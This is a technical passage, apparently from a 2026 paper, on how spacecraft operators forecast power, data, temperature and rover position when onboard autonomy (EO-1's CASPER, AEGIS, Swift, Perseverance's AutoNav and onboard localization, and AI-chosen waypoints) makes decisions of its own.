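In this 2026 paper, a breaker in a power unit trips again after the rover resets it, because a module inside has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but it doesn't work. The rover could take a working module from a neighbouring unit, but this would permanently damage a connector. A menu of choices written from the inventory would have included only the faulty spare.

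The same case also shows why operators limit a spacecraft's choices. The rover can't repair the connector, so the flight rules require permission from the ground, which takes about five minutes. That delay matters little while Earth is in view, but Earth may set before the rover finishes. Operators could approve the swap in advance, but only if they had thought of it.

Nobody appears to have measured how much science is lost in this way by using menus, and other gains would be easier to make first. Fox and colleagues cite an estimate that Sojourner, the first Mars rover, was idle at least half the time, either because it had finished its plan or because a fault had stopped it. A few extra activities prepared in advance could have filled some of that time. Perseverance's operators could also lengthen their menus, since the rover already runs nearly everything on them.

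For brief events, operators can approve a type of observation and let the spacecraft choose the target. They can then limit the time and energy it uses without knowing what it will look at.

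## Forecasting power and data when the spacecraft chooses its observations

Some spacecraft analyse their own measurements and start a new observation when they find something interesting, such as a lava flow. Engineers call such a finding a trigger. The new observation uses energy while it runs, storage until the data reaches the ground, and part of a relay pass. Operators have to reserve all three when they write the plan, before they know whether there will be a trigger. If they reserve too little, the spacecraft has to drop either the new observation or one they had promised to scientists, but if they reserve too much, the excess goes unused on most days.

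### Reserving room for triggers

Suppose a spacecraft passes 20 sites a day. Each site has a 20 percent chance of causing a trigger, independently of the others, and each triggered observation produces 1.5 gigabits of data. The probability of exactly k triggers in a day is

C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k sites out of 20. The average is 4 triggers, or 6 gigabits. There are six triggers or fewer on 91.3 percent of days and seven or fewer on 96.8 percent, so the 95th percentile is seven triggers, or 10.5 gigabits. In the worst case all 20 sites cause a trigger and the spacecraft needs 30 gigabits.

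Operators who reserve enough space for the worst case never lose an observation, but on an average day they leave 24 gigabits unused. Reserving enough for the 95th percentile takes about a third of the space. On 3.2 percent of days, however, the spacecraft produces more data than planned, and the excess takes up space reserved for something else.

They can prevent this with a cap, a rule that makes the software ignore every trigger after the seventh. The triggered data then never exceeds 10.5 gigabits. In return, the spacecraft discards at least one trigger on 3.2 percent of days. It loses about one every 22 days on average, or 1.1 percent of all triggers. Other caps give these results:

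| Cap | Data reserved | Days with a discarded trigger | Triggers lost per day | Average space unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 Gb | 37% | 0.70 | 1.0 Gb |
| 6 | 9 Gb | 8.7% | 0.13 | 3.2 Gb |
| 7 | 10.5 Gb | 3.2% | 0.045 | 4.6 Gb |
| 8 | 12 Gb | 1.0% | 0.013 | 6.0 Gb |
| 20 | 30 Gb | 0% | 0 | 24 Gb |

Reserving data for only the average number of triggers is a poor choice, because the spacecraft would lose a trigger on more than a third of days. Raising the reserve from seven triggers to eight would take up another 1.5 gigabits every day to save one observation a month.

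A simple cap keeps the earliest triggers, which may not be the best. If a day brings eight triggers under a cap of seven, and their order is unrelated to their value, the spacecraft has a 1 in 8 chance of discarding the best one.

Operators can also let triggered data replace data of lower priority. They might fill the 10.5 gigabits with seven routine images and have the data from each trigger replace one of them. The relay pass then carries a full load every day, so the volume is easy to forecast, but on an average day about four of the seven routine images don't arrive. This saves energy only if the spacecraft cancels routine images before taking them, so the trigger has to come early enough.

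The remaining method is to collect everything and decide afterwards what to send. In the example, the spacecraft would observe all 20 sites, store 30 gigabits, and transmit only the observations in which its software found something. Operators would know the energy and storage use in advance, but not the relay volume. The method suits a spacecraft that has energy and storage to spare but a slow link to Earth.

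JPL adapted this method for the older Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues report in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy* that only about 10 to 25 percent of the images in the rovers' cloud campaigns had clouds. The new software would let a rover take many more images and send the ones with clouds or dust devils. If it found more than the relay passes could carry, it would send a short summary of the number and type of events.

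A summary of an observation can be so small that operators can reserve enough data capacity for the worst case. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, explain that volcanic activity typically fills 5 to 30 pixels of a satellite image measuring 256 by 1,024. Sending only those pixels, at a few useful wavelengths, reduces the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A 1.5-gigabit observation would shrink to at most 1.5 megabits, so 20 of them would need no more than 30 megabits. But scientists lose the rest of the image unless they request it before the satellite deletes it.

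### When triggers come in clusters

All the percentages above depend on the triggers being independent. Volcanoes, storms and dust devils have active periods, so real triggers often come together.

Suppose each site has a 5 percent chance of a trigger on half of the days and a 35 percent chance on the other half. The average is still four triggers a day. But about 40 percent of the more active days have eight or more, so a cap of seven discards at least one trigger on about 20 percent of all days, up from 3.2 percent. The 95th percentile rises from 10.5 gigabits to 15.

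Operators who can predict whether a day will be quiet or active can reserve less space on average. They would reserve 4.5 gigabits for a quiet day and 16.5 for an active one, which averages 10.5. A warning from another satellite or a seasonal record of dust devils could therefore save as much space as a better onboard detector.

Clustering of triggered observations within a day matters more for energy than for data. Suppose each triggered observation uses 20 watt-hours and the spacecraft has a surplus of 40 watt-hours an hour for recharging. Seven triggers spread over a day hardly affect the battery. If all seven come within an hour, they take 100 watt-hours out of it. A daily cap doesn't prevent this, so operators also need an hourly or per-orbit limit, or an onboard check of the battery before each observation.

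### Earth Observing One

Earth Observing One (EO-1), a NASA satellite launched in November 2000, revised its plans in response to events it detected itself. According to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, a poster by the developers, the autonomy software ran the satellite from 2004 to 2017, acquired more than 67,000 images and issued about 3 million commands.

The 2005 paper by Chien and colleagues uses Mount Etna as its example. Scientists send the satellite a list of places to watch, and CASPER, the onboard planner, schedules an image of the volcano. Software then checks 12 of the image's more than 220 wavelength bands for fresh lava. If it finds any, it requests another image, which CASPER tries to fit into the plan on a later pass. If it finds none, the satellite doesn't send the image. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* says this process cut the response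 time from several days to several hours.

Operators couldn't know which targets would cause a trigger, but they prepared much of the response in advance. Software on the ground calculated when each target would be in view and where the satellite had to point, and operators uploaded the results as a table. Sherwood and colleagues describe another simplification, in which the satellite pointed straight down after every scene and reset the wheels that turned it. Every turn then began from the same position, so its settings were correct whatever order the scenes came in.

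The extra turns took time that the satellite could have used for imaging. Chien, Tran and colleagues (2010), in *Timeline-based Space Operations Scheduling with External Constraints*, tested an upgrade that managed the instruments' temperatures better and allowed up to four scenes in a row without returning to the starting position. For four sample weeks, the new ground scheduler scheduled an average of 217 scenes a week, compared with 130 for the old one.

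#### Storage

Storage was the hardest resource to plan around. Each scene produced 13 to 48 gigabits, according to Sherwood and colleagues, and the recorder limited the number of files and their total size. A planner on the ground predicted when the recorder would fill, then added relay passes to empty it and commands to delete the files afterwards.

The prediction was often slightly wrong because the instruments commonly recorded for several seconds longer than planned. If a 20-gigabit scene takes 8 seconds and the data builds up evenly, two extra seconds add 5 gigabits. After each observation, CASPER compared its own figure for free space with the recorder's and corrected it. The ground forecast was not corrected until the next telemetry arrived.

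EO-1 made room for triggered observations mainly by replacing lower-priority scenes. Every scene had a priority from 0 to 999, and in the weekly schedule a higher-priority scene took precedence over any number of conflicting lower-priority ones. One scene with priority 900 could displace three with priority 899. Scientists with high-priority requests could rely on the schedule much more than those with low-priority ones. Sherwood and colleagues acknowledge that the satellite sometimes couldn't carry out a request from the ground because observations it had triggered itself had already used the resources.

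The 2010 paper by Chien and colleagues gives some idea of what would have been lost by reserving storage for triggers instead. They calculated the best possible schedules under simplified rules that ignored the satellite's turning and temperature limits. The best schedule had 243 scenes a week with the real storage limit and 419 with unlimited storage. But both schedules had the same score, 1,286, when each priority level was given ten times the weight of the one below. Extra storage only added low-priority scenes, so reserving some for triggers would probably have removed mostly low-priority ones. The operators had already avoided requesting high-priority scenes that they expected to conflict, so this comparison may understate the value of storage.

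#### How often the satellite changed the plan

By 2006 the software had made more than 4,000 observations since its validation, and more than 400 times it had analysed an image and triggered another observation. That is roughly one trigger for every ten observations, but the count includes a period of experiments, and Sherwood and colleagues don't say how it varied from week to week.

The rate was probably higher for volcanoes. According to NASA Earth Observatory, EO-1 watched 100 of them and automatically imaged any where another satellite had detected a hot spot. If EO-1's own software then found heat, it scheduled another image at the next opportunity. NASA reports that over 35 percent of the scenes prompted by these alerts showed heat. If operators expected 20 such scenes, each with a 35 percent chance of leading to another image, they would plan for an average of seven follow-ups and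 a 95th percentile of 11.

Clouds also changed the plan. JPL notes that they cover more than half of the Earth's middle latitudes at any time. EO-1 could discard a cloudy image and photograph another target, which JPL estimated would double the number of usable images. The new image would use the storage freed by deleting the cloudy one, so operators could forecast the amount of data on the recorder more accurately than its contents.

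#### Temperature and the onboard plan

Triggers also affected the temperature of Hyperion, the instrument that the detection software relied on. Hyperion warmed up while it was on, and taking too many images in a row would overheat it. One of its two detector modules cooled so slowly that its temperature depended on how operators had used it over several days. An unplanned image in the morning could therefore prevent a planned one in the afternoon.

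The developers first tried simple temperature models, but these became inaccurate when many scenes were close together. They settled on a model that stepped through the schedule, raising the predicted temperature when the instrument was on and lowering it when it was off. It matched the real temperatures only roughly, but they considered it good enough to decide whether a set of scenes would overheat the instrument and how long the instrument needed to warm up. NASA credits better temperature modelling with a 33 percent increase in the rate of imaging, so the mission had been missing scenes because of the earlier forecasts.

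CASPER planned in detail only about six hours ahead, because it had 32 megabytes of working memory for its plans and a detailed plan for a week would have needed about 224. It kept only a rough outline of the rest of the week, so operators couldn't get a detailed weekly timetable from the satellite.

Afterwards, engineers could retrace CASPER's decisions from a telemetry packet of at most 248 bytes. The packet recorded each change CASPER made to the plan and each measurement that differed from its model. It was too small to include the conditions in which CASPER had started, so engineers also had to recreate those to reproduce a decision.

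### AEGIS

AEGIS, the target-selection software on Mars rovers, changes the forecast much less. It began operating on Opportunity in 2010, Curiosity in 2016 and Perseverance in 2022, according to Hazelrig and colleagues. It finds rocks in a wide-angle image, ranks them by properties the scientists have chosen, and points an instrument at the best ones. This is useful after a drive, when nobody on Earth has yet seen the rover's new surroundings.

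AEGIS chooses where the instrument points, but operators decide whether to schedule the observation, how many targets it may include and how many measurements the instrument makes on each. If they allow two targets, and each takes 12 minutes and produces 20 megabits, the plan needs 24 minutes and 40 megabits for the measurements, whichever rocks AEGIS picks.

Operators still can't predict exactly how long AEGIS will take to analyse the image, usually between tens of seconds and a few minutes, or whether it will find a suitable rock. They can easily allow for both by reserving enough for the longest likely analysis, and if there is no suitable rock, the rover uses less than they reserved. The worst case is close to the typical one, so reserving enough to cover it wastes little.

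This may be one reason why the Spirit and Opportunity mission approved AEGIS when it turned down CASPER.

### Swift

Swift, a NASA telescope launched in 2004, had to respond much faster than EO-1 because it studied gamma-ray bursts, flashes from distant stellar explosions that may last only seconds. Its wide-field detector found about 100 a year. For each burst, onboard software compared its importance with that of the current target and checked that the telescopes could safely point there. If the burst had priority and the pointing was safe, Swift turned towards it, usually within a minute or two.

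Operators still wrote a timeline of planned observations with fixed times. If Swift left the timeline to observe a burst, it rejoined at whatever observation was scheduled for the moment it returned. It missed the observations in between, but the later ones stayed on time. If it had resumed where it left off, one burst would have delayed every later observation.

If bursts arrive independently at a rate of 100 a year, about 76 percent of days have none, 21 percent have one and 3 percent have more than one. If each burst displaces six hours of planned observations, the yearly total is about 600 hours, or 7 percent of the time. Operators can forecast this total fairly well, since the number of bursts would fall between about 80 and 120 in most years. For a particular observation next Tuesday, they can only say that it has roughly a 7 percent chance of losing its slot.

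Power and data are probably easier to forecast for a telescope like Swift than for EO-1. Swift is always observing something, so when it turns to a burst, it replaces one observation with another that uses the same instruments. The totals still change somewhat, because a bright burst produces more data than a faint galaxy and the turn uses energy.

### Dynamic targeting

In dynamic targeting, a satellite looks ahead along its orbit and decides what to photograph just before it gets there. JPL began testing this in orbit in July 2025, on a small commercial satellite. The satellite tilted forward to photograph the ground about 500 kilometres ahead, and onboard software looked for clouds. If the view was clear, the satellite photographed the ground as it passed over. At about 7.5 kilometres a second, it covers that distance in about 67 seconds, so operators can't take part in the decision and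 learn of it only later.

Cloud-avoidance software can only remove observations from the plan. Suppose a satellite has 20 targets, each with a 50 percent chance of being cloudy. It would take ten pictures on average, 14 at the 95th percentile, and never more than the 20 it would have taken without the software. Operators can safely reserve power and data for all 20, plus the energy for the look-ahead pictures and extra turns. On an average day, half of what they reserve for the 20 pictures goes unused unless the satellite has other targets to use the remaining capacity.

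Forecasting is harder if the satellite searches for rare events such as eruptions or storms, because each detection adds an observation. Operators would have to choose a percentile or a cap, as in the invented example. Detections could cluster heavily, since one storm system might cause triggers at many neighbouring targets within a minute.

Chien lists dynamic targeting among the technologies in a flight programme that began in autumn 2024 and may involve up to 50 spacecraft and other assets over three years. His talk gives no results for it. The programme also plans to let satellites request observations from one another, so one satellite's power and data could depend on what another has seen.

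### Perseverance's power forecast

Perseverance's onboard planner doesn't respond to scientific discoveries, but it decides whether there is enough energy for optional activities. Operators therefore have to forecast energy without knowing exactly what the rover will do.

Waldram explains that their cautious power model makes it hard to use the energy that OBP saves. If the model predicts that the battery's charge will fall to 42 percent, just above the 40 percent limit, planners can add only a small activity. If the charge on Mars then never falls below 52 percent, the rover could have done a much larger one.

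By the time the telemetry shows the surplus, the battery may already be full. OBP then keeps the computer on to use up the excess, which, according to Waldram, drains the battery more than shunting would. Suppose the generator makes 90 watts and the rover uses 120 while awake and idle. An hour awake drains 30 watt-hours from the battery, whereas an hour of shunting would leave it full. The rover needs about 20 more minutes of sleep to recover that energy, and if handover comes first, the next plan starts with less charge.

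Besides adding optional activities, Waldram suggests reconciling the power models and letting the battery run lower. A battery that starts emptier has more room for any energy the rover saves. But its charge also gets closer to the minimum, where a forecast error does more harm, so planners need a more accurate forecast before they can safely let it run lower.

This is harder because the mission was still using three power models in March 2025. If they predicted minimum charges of 39, 41 and 45 percent for the same plan, the plan would fail the 40 percent limit in one model and pass in the other two. If planners always used the lowest figure, they would be exposed to the errors of whichever model was most cautious that day. Waldram also lists inconsistencies between power models as a contributing cause of activities that failed or ran late.

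How much charge the planners could recover depends on how steady the forecast error is. Suppose that on five sols the actual minimum charge is 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 percentage points above the forecast. Planners could safely use another 9 points every sol. If the differences were −5, 5, 10, 15 and 25 points, the average would also be 10, but planners who used another 10 points every sol would go below the limit on two of the five. Neither Waldram nor Hazelrig and colleagues say which pattern is closer to Perseverance's.

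Hazelrig and colleagues say that despite these errors, the system has allowed plans that would have broken the power limits under any other method, with energy left over for optional activities. They helped build and run the system, and they don't say how many such plans there were.

OBP helps less with data. Its data-volume optimization is switched off, so forecasting how much the relay passes will carry and choosing what to send remain mostly the ground's job.

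### Published forecast errors

Few missions appear to have published how far their forecasts were from what happened:

| Mission or system | Published error in the forecast of power, data or time |
|---|---|
| Curiosity | Energy 8 to 10 percent too high and computer time about 4 percent too high, averaged over three campaigns |
| Perseverance | The predicted charge is usually too low, but by an unstated amount |
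| Earth Observing One | Charts of predicted and measured instrument temperatures, without an error figure |
| AEGIS | None available |
| Swift | None available |
| Dynamic targeting | None available |

Curiosity's figures come from sols under master sequences, when the rover made few choices of its own, so they provide little evidence about forecasting triggers. A chart in Chien's talk, which also appears to come from Curiosity, shows a 10 percent difference between predicted and actual charge, but this is a single example of the problem.

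EO-1's success criteria didn't cover forecasts. To pass its flight tests, the satellite had to choose and photograph a new target five times based on its own analysis, at least once within 48 hours. The tests established that triggers worked, but operators could have passed them without predicting how many triggers would occur.

A mission that records its triggers could easily check its reservations. In the example of 20 sites, operators who reserve room for seven triggers should run out on about 3 days in 100. If the triggers are independent and the 20 percent estimate is right, the chance of running out on ten or more of those 100 days is well under 1 percent. If operators ran out on 20 days, as they would with the quiet and active periods described above, they would know to change the estimate or the reservation.

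## Planning the next day when a drive's end point is uncertain

An eruption or a dust devil changes how much power and data a spacecraft has left. A drive also changes where the next plan starts. It can affect every part of a plan's end state, which is the spacecraft's position, energy, stored data and temperatures when the plan finishes. The rover may stop early because it finds no safe path, or steer around a rock and arrive from another side. It may slip on sand and cover less ground than its wheels have turned. Even in the right place, it may face a direction in which its body blocks the antenna's view of Earth, or a ridge may hide the outcrop scientists wanted to photograph.

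### How closely operators can forecast a drive

*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, by Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, lists the planned duration and actual distance of 24 drives the rover made in spring 2022. On 21 of them, the rover covered 65 to 76 metres per planned hour, averaging 71. For a drive planned to last three hours, a planner could therefore have forecast 214 metres and usually been within 18 metres of the actual distance.

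The other three drives fell well short of that rate. One stopped after 14 metres because the rover found no safe path, and another ended at 127 metres when its computer restarted. The third was a short drive of 68 metres, so setup probably took a larger share of the time.

An error of 18 metres in the length of a long drive is small, but Perseverance's arm is only about 2 metres long. Operators therefore can't tell which rocks will be in reach until they have images from the place where the rover stopped.

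They also need those images to check whether the arm can work safely. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues) describes the checks for an abrasion, in which the rover grinds a patch of rock flat. The arm has to press the drill down with 350 newtons of force, and six placements of tools and cameras have to clear the surrounding ground. Later, PIXL, an X-ray instrument, has to sit 2.55 centimetres from the abraded surface. An orbital map with pixels 25 centimetres wide is too coarse to show whether there is room. New software, which still needs images of the rock, has cut the time for these checks from hours to seconds, and an abrasion and its follow-up measurements now take two planning cycles instead of three.

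### Restricted sols

A sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so images that the rover sends at the same Mars time every afternoon arrive later each day by the planners' clocks, returning to the same hour after about five weeks. This regularly causes restricted sols, when the end-of-day data arrives too late for the next plan.

Suppose a team works a fixed nine-hour shift, needs six hours to plan, and must have the next commands ready 17 hours after the images arrive. The shift can start anywhere from 3 hours before the images arrive to 11 hours after, a span of 14 hours in a 24.7-hour sol. The team can therefore use the images on about 57 percent of sols, and the other 43 percent are restricted. Gaines and colleagues reported a similar figure of 41 percent for Curiosity, although a real team can move its shifts and Curiosity's plans took longer than six hours to write.

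The following timeline compares the two cases after a drive to a new outcrop:

| Mars time | Images arrive in time | Images arrive too late |
|---|---|---|
| Sol 1, 11:00–14:00 | The rover drives | The rover drives |
| Sol 1, 16:30 | The team receives the images and starts planning | The images arrive after the team has finished the plan for sol 2 |
| Sol 2, 09:30 | The rover receives a plan for a rock beside it | The rover receives a plan that names no nearby rock |
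| Sol 2, 11:00–14:00 | The arm examines the rock | The rover photographs the sky and recharges |
| Sol 2, evening | The team plans the next drive | The team chooses the rock |

The restricted sol delays the arm work by a full sol and lengthens the campaign at the outcrop. The rover can still do something useful on sol 2, and the extra charge may help later. The same delay can halve the pace of a long traverse, because the rover can drive only every other sol if planners have to see where each drive ended before they command another. Over ten restricted sols, at 200 metres a drive, it would cover 1 kilometre instead of 2.

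Perseverance's team plans five days a week, so Friday's plan usually covers three sols. The team knows where the first drive will start, but has to plan each later drive without knowing where the one before it will end.

### How a rover estimates its position

Planners mark hazards on a map, so the rover has to estimate its position on that map while it drives. The simplest method is wheel odometry, which multiplies the number of wheel turns by the wheel's circumference. Slip makes the result too large. If the wheels turn through a distance w and a fraction s of it is lost to slip, the rover moves

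d = (1 − s) × w.

With 10 percent slip, 100 metres of wheel motion moves the rover 90 metres. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, reports slip above 94 percent on a sandy slope of about 20 degrees, where the same wheel motion would have moved the rover less than 6 metres.

Gyroscopes track the rover's turns, but their errors build up. A heading error of 1 degree puts the rover's position estimate 1.7 metres to one side after a 100-metre drive. Perseverance corrects its heading by finding the Sun with a camera.

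Visual odometry measures slip directly. The rover takes a pair of images about once every metre, finds the same features in successive pairs, and calculates how far it has moved. Perseverance has used the method on more than 99 percent of its driving, with a success rate of 99.83 percent. The method doesn't work on ground with no features to follow. In late 2024, a bland stretch of 75 metres caused 34 visual odometry failures, 42 percent of the mission's total up to December 2025. The team got the rover across by requiring only one successful measurement every 20 metres, since the rover's design lets it free itself even after turning its wheels that far without moving forward.

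Each visual measurement also has a tiny error, and these errors add up. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-sol drive of 655.8 metres, during which the rover's estimate of its position uncertainty grew from zero to 32.92 metres, or 5 percent of the distance. Based on that drive, the uncertainty after 100 metres would be about 5 metres if it grows in proportion to distance, or about 13 metres if the errors are independent and it grows with the square root of distance.

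Both figures come from the rover's own estimate of its error, which the mission uses to keep it away from hazards, so the actual error may be smaller. But JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) puts the error on long drives at up to 35 metres, so the estimate probably doesn't greatly overstate it.

People on Earth remove the accumulated error by matching the rover's panorama to an orbital map. Nash, Dwight and colleagues (2024), in *Censible*, expect this to be accurate to about half a metre. Here is how the methods compare with the arm's reach of about 2 metres:

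| Method | Error after a 100-metre drive | Compared with the arm's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel odometry with 10 percent uncorrected slip | 10 m | 5 times |
| Visual odometry, by the rover's own estimate | about 5 m | 2.5 times |
| Matching a panorama to an orbital map | about 0.5 m | a quarter |
| Choosing a target in images taken after the drive | about 0.03 m | less than a fiftieth |

The last figure is the sideways uncertainty in placing an arm instrument on a target that operators choose from the rover's engineering camera images. It is small because the images show the rock's position relative to the rover, so the error that built up during the drive no longer matters. With a more accurate map position, the rover could stop close enough for its arm to reach a particular boulder, but the team would still have to see the boulder before choosing where to place the instrument.

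### Human-directed and autonomous driving

In a directed drive, rover planners choose the path from images of the ground ahead. They can forecast the path well, apart from slip, but usually only for about the first 30 metres. Beyond that, they can let the rover steer itself. Perseverance's navigation software, AutoNav, maps the terrain as the rover moves and picks a safe route between waypoints that people have set. The planners then know the waypoints but not the path between them.

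Earlier rovers seldom drove autonomously because they had to stop to compute. Rankin and colleagues say autonomous driving made them 4 to 10 times slower, and planners mostly used it to add tens of metres to the end of a directed drive. It accounted for less than 7 percent of their driving. For Spirit and Opportunity the share was about 5 percent, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Curiosity had driven only 1.1 kilometres autonomously by April 2022, partly because of damage to its wheels.

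Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, so it can plan its path while it drives. Through sol 1710, it averaged 93 metres an hour when avoiding hazards itself with AutoNav and 82 when following a path from Earth. Planners on Earth may have chosen the path on harder ground, so AutoNav may not be faster on the same terrain.

JPL says the rover has used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain on more than 90 percent of its distance. On about 75 percent of its distance, it could also change its path, and this figure is more useful for forecasting. On most of the remaining distance, it mapped the terrain but kept to the planners' route.

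On 19 June 2025, the rover drove 411.7 metres, the longest drive any rover had made on Mars in one sol. On 11 October 2026, its total distance reached 45.22 kilometres, passing Opportunity's record for driving on another world.

AutoNav did much worse in complex terrain. In spring 2024, Perseverance reached ground with more rocks and steeper slopes than its cautious settings allowed, and planners had to direct its drives for two months. The 35 drives in that period averaged 43 metres, with a standard deviation of 23. All 143 AutoNav drives in the same comparison averaged 130 metres, with a standard deviation of 81. The directed drives therefore varied less in metres, but almost as much relative to their average length. Part of the variation arose because planners allowed more time on some sols than on others.

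The team then raised the maximum tilt at which AutoNav would plan a path from 16 to 20 degrees, and later to 24. Before the second increase, the team ran thousands of simulated drives to check that the rover would stay safe. They also reduced the clearance required under the rover's body from 25 to 20 centimetres. These changes let the rover drive farther but made experience from the first three years a less reliable guide to where it would stop.

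### The rapid traverse of 2022

The 24 drives in the earlier calculation came from a campaign to reach an ancient river delta as fast as possible. The campaign ran from sol 379 to sol 409, in March and April 2022, before OBP went into use. Perseverance drove 5,063 metres in that time, 94.8 percent of it under AutoNav.

The planners chose a 4.8-kilometre route around a field of sand ripples instead of a direct route of about 2.4 kilometres. They expected 200 to 250 metres a sol on the long route, and less than 50 metres on many sols of the short one. At 50 metres a sol, the short route would have taken 48 drives. The long route was also easier to forecast, because the rover had already crossed similar ground using AutoNav. The team predicted 22 drives averaging 218 metres of progress, and the rover took 24 drives averaging 201 metres.

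The team planned 27 drives. One was never sent because a ground tool for simulating sequences failed. The rover missed two more, planned for sols 391 and 392, because its computer restarted on sol 390, the first sol of a three-sol plan. The team spent the two sols after the plan ended recovering and taking new images, so the restart led to four sols without driving.

The restart shows the risk of planning several sols ahead. A team that had planned only sol 390 could have responded sooner, though someone would have had to work that weekend.

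Two more drives stopped early, on sols 385 and 390, so 22 of the 27 planned drives ran for the time allowed. The campaign's own operators reported these figures, for a route they had picked because it suited the rover.

### Limits on where a drive can end

Planners can't choose exactly where a long autonomous drive will end, but they can rule out dangerous places. They draw keep-out zones on the map around hazards that AutoNav can't detect, such as soft sand, and keep-in zones that the rover mustn't leave. As the rover's position becomes less certain, its software enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones.

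Position uncertainty can close a narrow passage, because an uncertainty of u metres widens the keep-out zone on each side by u metres and closes any corridor less than 2u metres wide. On sol 385, Perseverance had driven 470 metres since the start of its three-sol plan when it reached a gap between two crater rims. An uncertainty of 5 percent of that distance would have been about 23.5 metres, enough to close any gap narrower than 47 metres. The rover stopped 14 metres into that sol's drive.

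The planners couldn't prevent the early stop, but they had expected it because they knew where the gap was and roughly how uncertain the rover's position would be. New images let them reset that uncertainty, and the rover drove through the gap the next sol.

Time limits make it easier to forecast when a drive will end. A relay pass set the limit on 16 of the 27 planned drives in the 2022 campaign, and the Sun getting too low for good navigation images set it on eight. Operators can calculate both times in advance. Because the rover can't drive past the limit, its energy use is also roughly capped. By the Curiosity study's rule of thumb, a drive that stops two hours early leaves about 200 watt-hours more than forecast if the rover then sits idle, or nearly 400 if it goes to sleep.

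A distance limit makes the end point easier to forecast than a time limit does. At the slowest of the 21 normal rates in 2022, a three-hour drive would cover 196 metres. If the planners set the final waypoint at 190 metres, the rover would reach it at any of those rates and stop there. The drive would be about 24 metres shorter on average than a full three-hour drive. Position error could still leave the rover several metres from the intended place, and a fault could stop it on the way.

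Limits on slip protect the rover but cause early stops. AutoNav's standard limit was 60 percent, at which the wheels turn 2.5 metres for each metre of progress. For the steep climb out of the crater, the team prepared tables of expected slip for particular kinds of ground, so it could raise the limit to as much as 80 percent where the slope was slippery but otherwise safe.

After the drive, the rover takes a standard set of images of the ground around its wheels and the direction it will most likely drive next, and sends them before almost everything else. Planners choose the camera directions relative to the rover, so they can write the imaging commands without knowing where it will stop. AutoNav can also look for a stopping place where the rover can safely turn to give its antenna a clear view of Earth.

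Planners schedule AEGIS observations for the time before they have seen the images, along with work that needs no known target, such as sky pictures, weather measurements and panoramas.

### Driving on from an unknown place

The planners can also order another drive without knowing where the last one ended. Rankin and colleagues explain that the rover stores the number of its current route segment and keeps it when the computer shuts down. When the next drive begins, the rover reads the number and continues from that segment.

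Suppose a route has ten segments and the rover stops during the sixth. On a restricted sol, the planners send the same ten segments again with four more at the end. The rover skips the first five, finishes the sixth and continues towards the fourteenth. The same commands would work if it had stopped during the third.

The team first used these extension drives on sols 407 to 409, when the rover covered 699.9 metres. The team planned sol 408 without data from the drive on sol 407. Rankin and colleagues estimate that such drives can make restricted periods almost twice as efficient. But planners must check that the new commands are safe from anywhere along the earlier route, and the position error keeps growing until someone matches a new panorama to the map.

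### Fixing the rover's position on board

Since February 2026, Perseverance has been able to do that matching itself. The method, which JPL calls Mars Global Localization, uses the algorithm described by Nash and colleagues:

1. The rover photographs its surroundings with up to five pairs of images, and the software uses each pair to measure distances.
2. It combines the images into an overhead picture with pixels 25 centimetres wide.
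3. For each pixel, it records which of the eight neighbouring pixels are brighter, and does the same for the orbital map. This pattern changes less with the lighting than the brightness itself does.
4. It slides the picture over the part of the map where the rover could be. At each position it counts the mismatches in the pattern and adds a smaller penalty for differences in ground height.
5. It takes the best match and refines it to a fraction of a pixel.

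Searching 30 metres in each direction means comparing 240 × 240, or 57,600, positions. On panoramas from 264 earlier stops, the software's position was on average 0.36 metres from the one people found by hand, and never more than 1.07 metres away. A standard method of comparing images was wrong by more than 5 metres at 225 of the stops. The positions found by hand are accurate only to about half a metre, so the 0.36 metres measures how closely the software's positions match those found by hand.

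The software runs on a processor that the rover originally used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. This processor is much faster than the rover's main computers but isn't built to withstand radiation, and some of its memory has become unreliable. Maimone and colleagues found that repeated runs with identical inputs no longer gave exactly the same position. The results differed by less than a millimetre, which is too little to affect a forecast.

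A larger memory error could be dangerous, so the team stopped the software from using the faulty memory and had the rover repeat the calculation. The rover accepts a position only if two results agree to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive, the first attempt failed a file check, the next two agreed, and the rover updated its position. A second test succeeded on 16 February.

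JPL says the method takes about two minutes, whereas waiting for a position from Earth can take a day or more. An uncertainty of 5 percent would grow to 50 metres over a 1-kilometre drive. If the rover fixed its position every 200 metres, and each fix left 1 to 2 metres of uncertainty, the total would stay below about 12 metres. A gap like the one on sol 385 would then be less likely to stop the rover.

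JPL describes the possible driving distance as "potentially unlimited", but the rover needs an onboard map of the area, and the one used in February covered about 1 square kilometre. The rover also has to stop for relay passes and when the Sun is low. Position fixes make drives less likely to end early and so easier for operators to forecast. But images don't reach Earth any sooner, so on a restricted sol the team still can't choose a rock for the arm.

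### Waypoints chosen by an AI model

In December 2025, the team also tried using Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, to choose waypoints from the ground, a job that rover planners normally do. Engineers gave the models orbital images and slope data. The models identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), engineers tested the drive commands on a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, before sending them to Mars. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands worked with the flight software. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

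An AI model may propose a different route each time someone asks it, but that matters little for forecasting here because the engineers had a fixed list of waypoints before uplink and could simulate it as they would a human planner's list. The simulation couldn't include rocks too small to appear in the orbital data, so the rover still had to detect those itself.

The second drive took two and a half hours at about 98 metres an hour, close to the rover's usual speed under AutoNav. JPL published a map of the planned and actual routes, but didn't say how far apart they were, how much the engineers changed the AI's waypoints, or what route a human planner would have chosen over the same ground.

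## Surprises and operators' mental models

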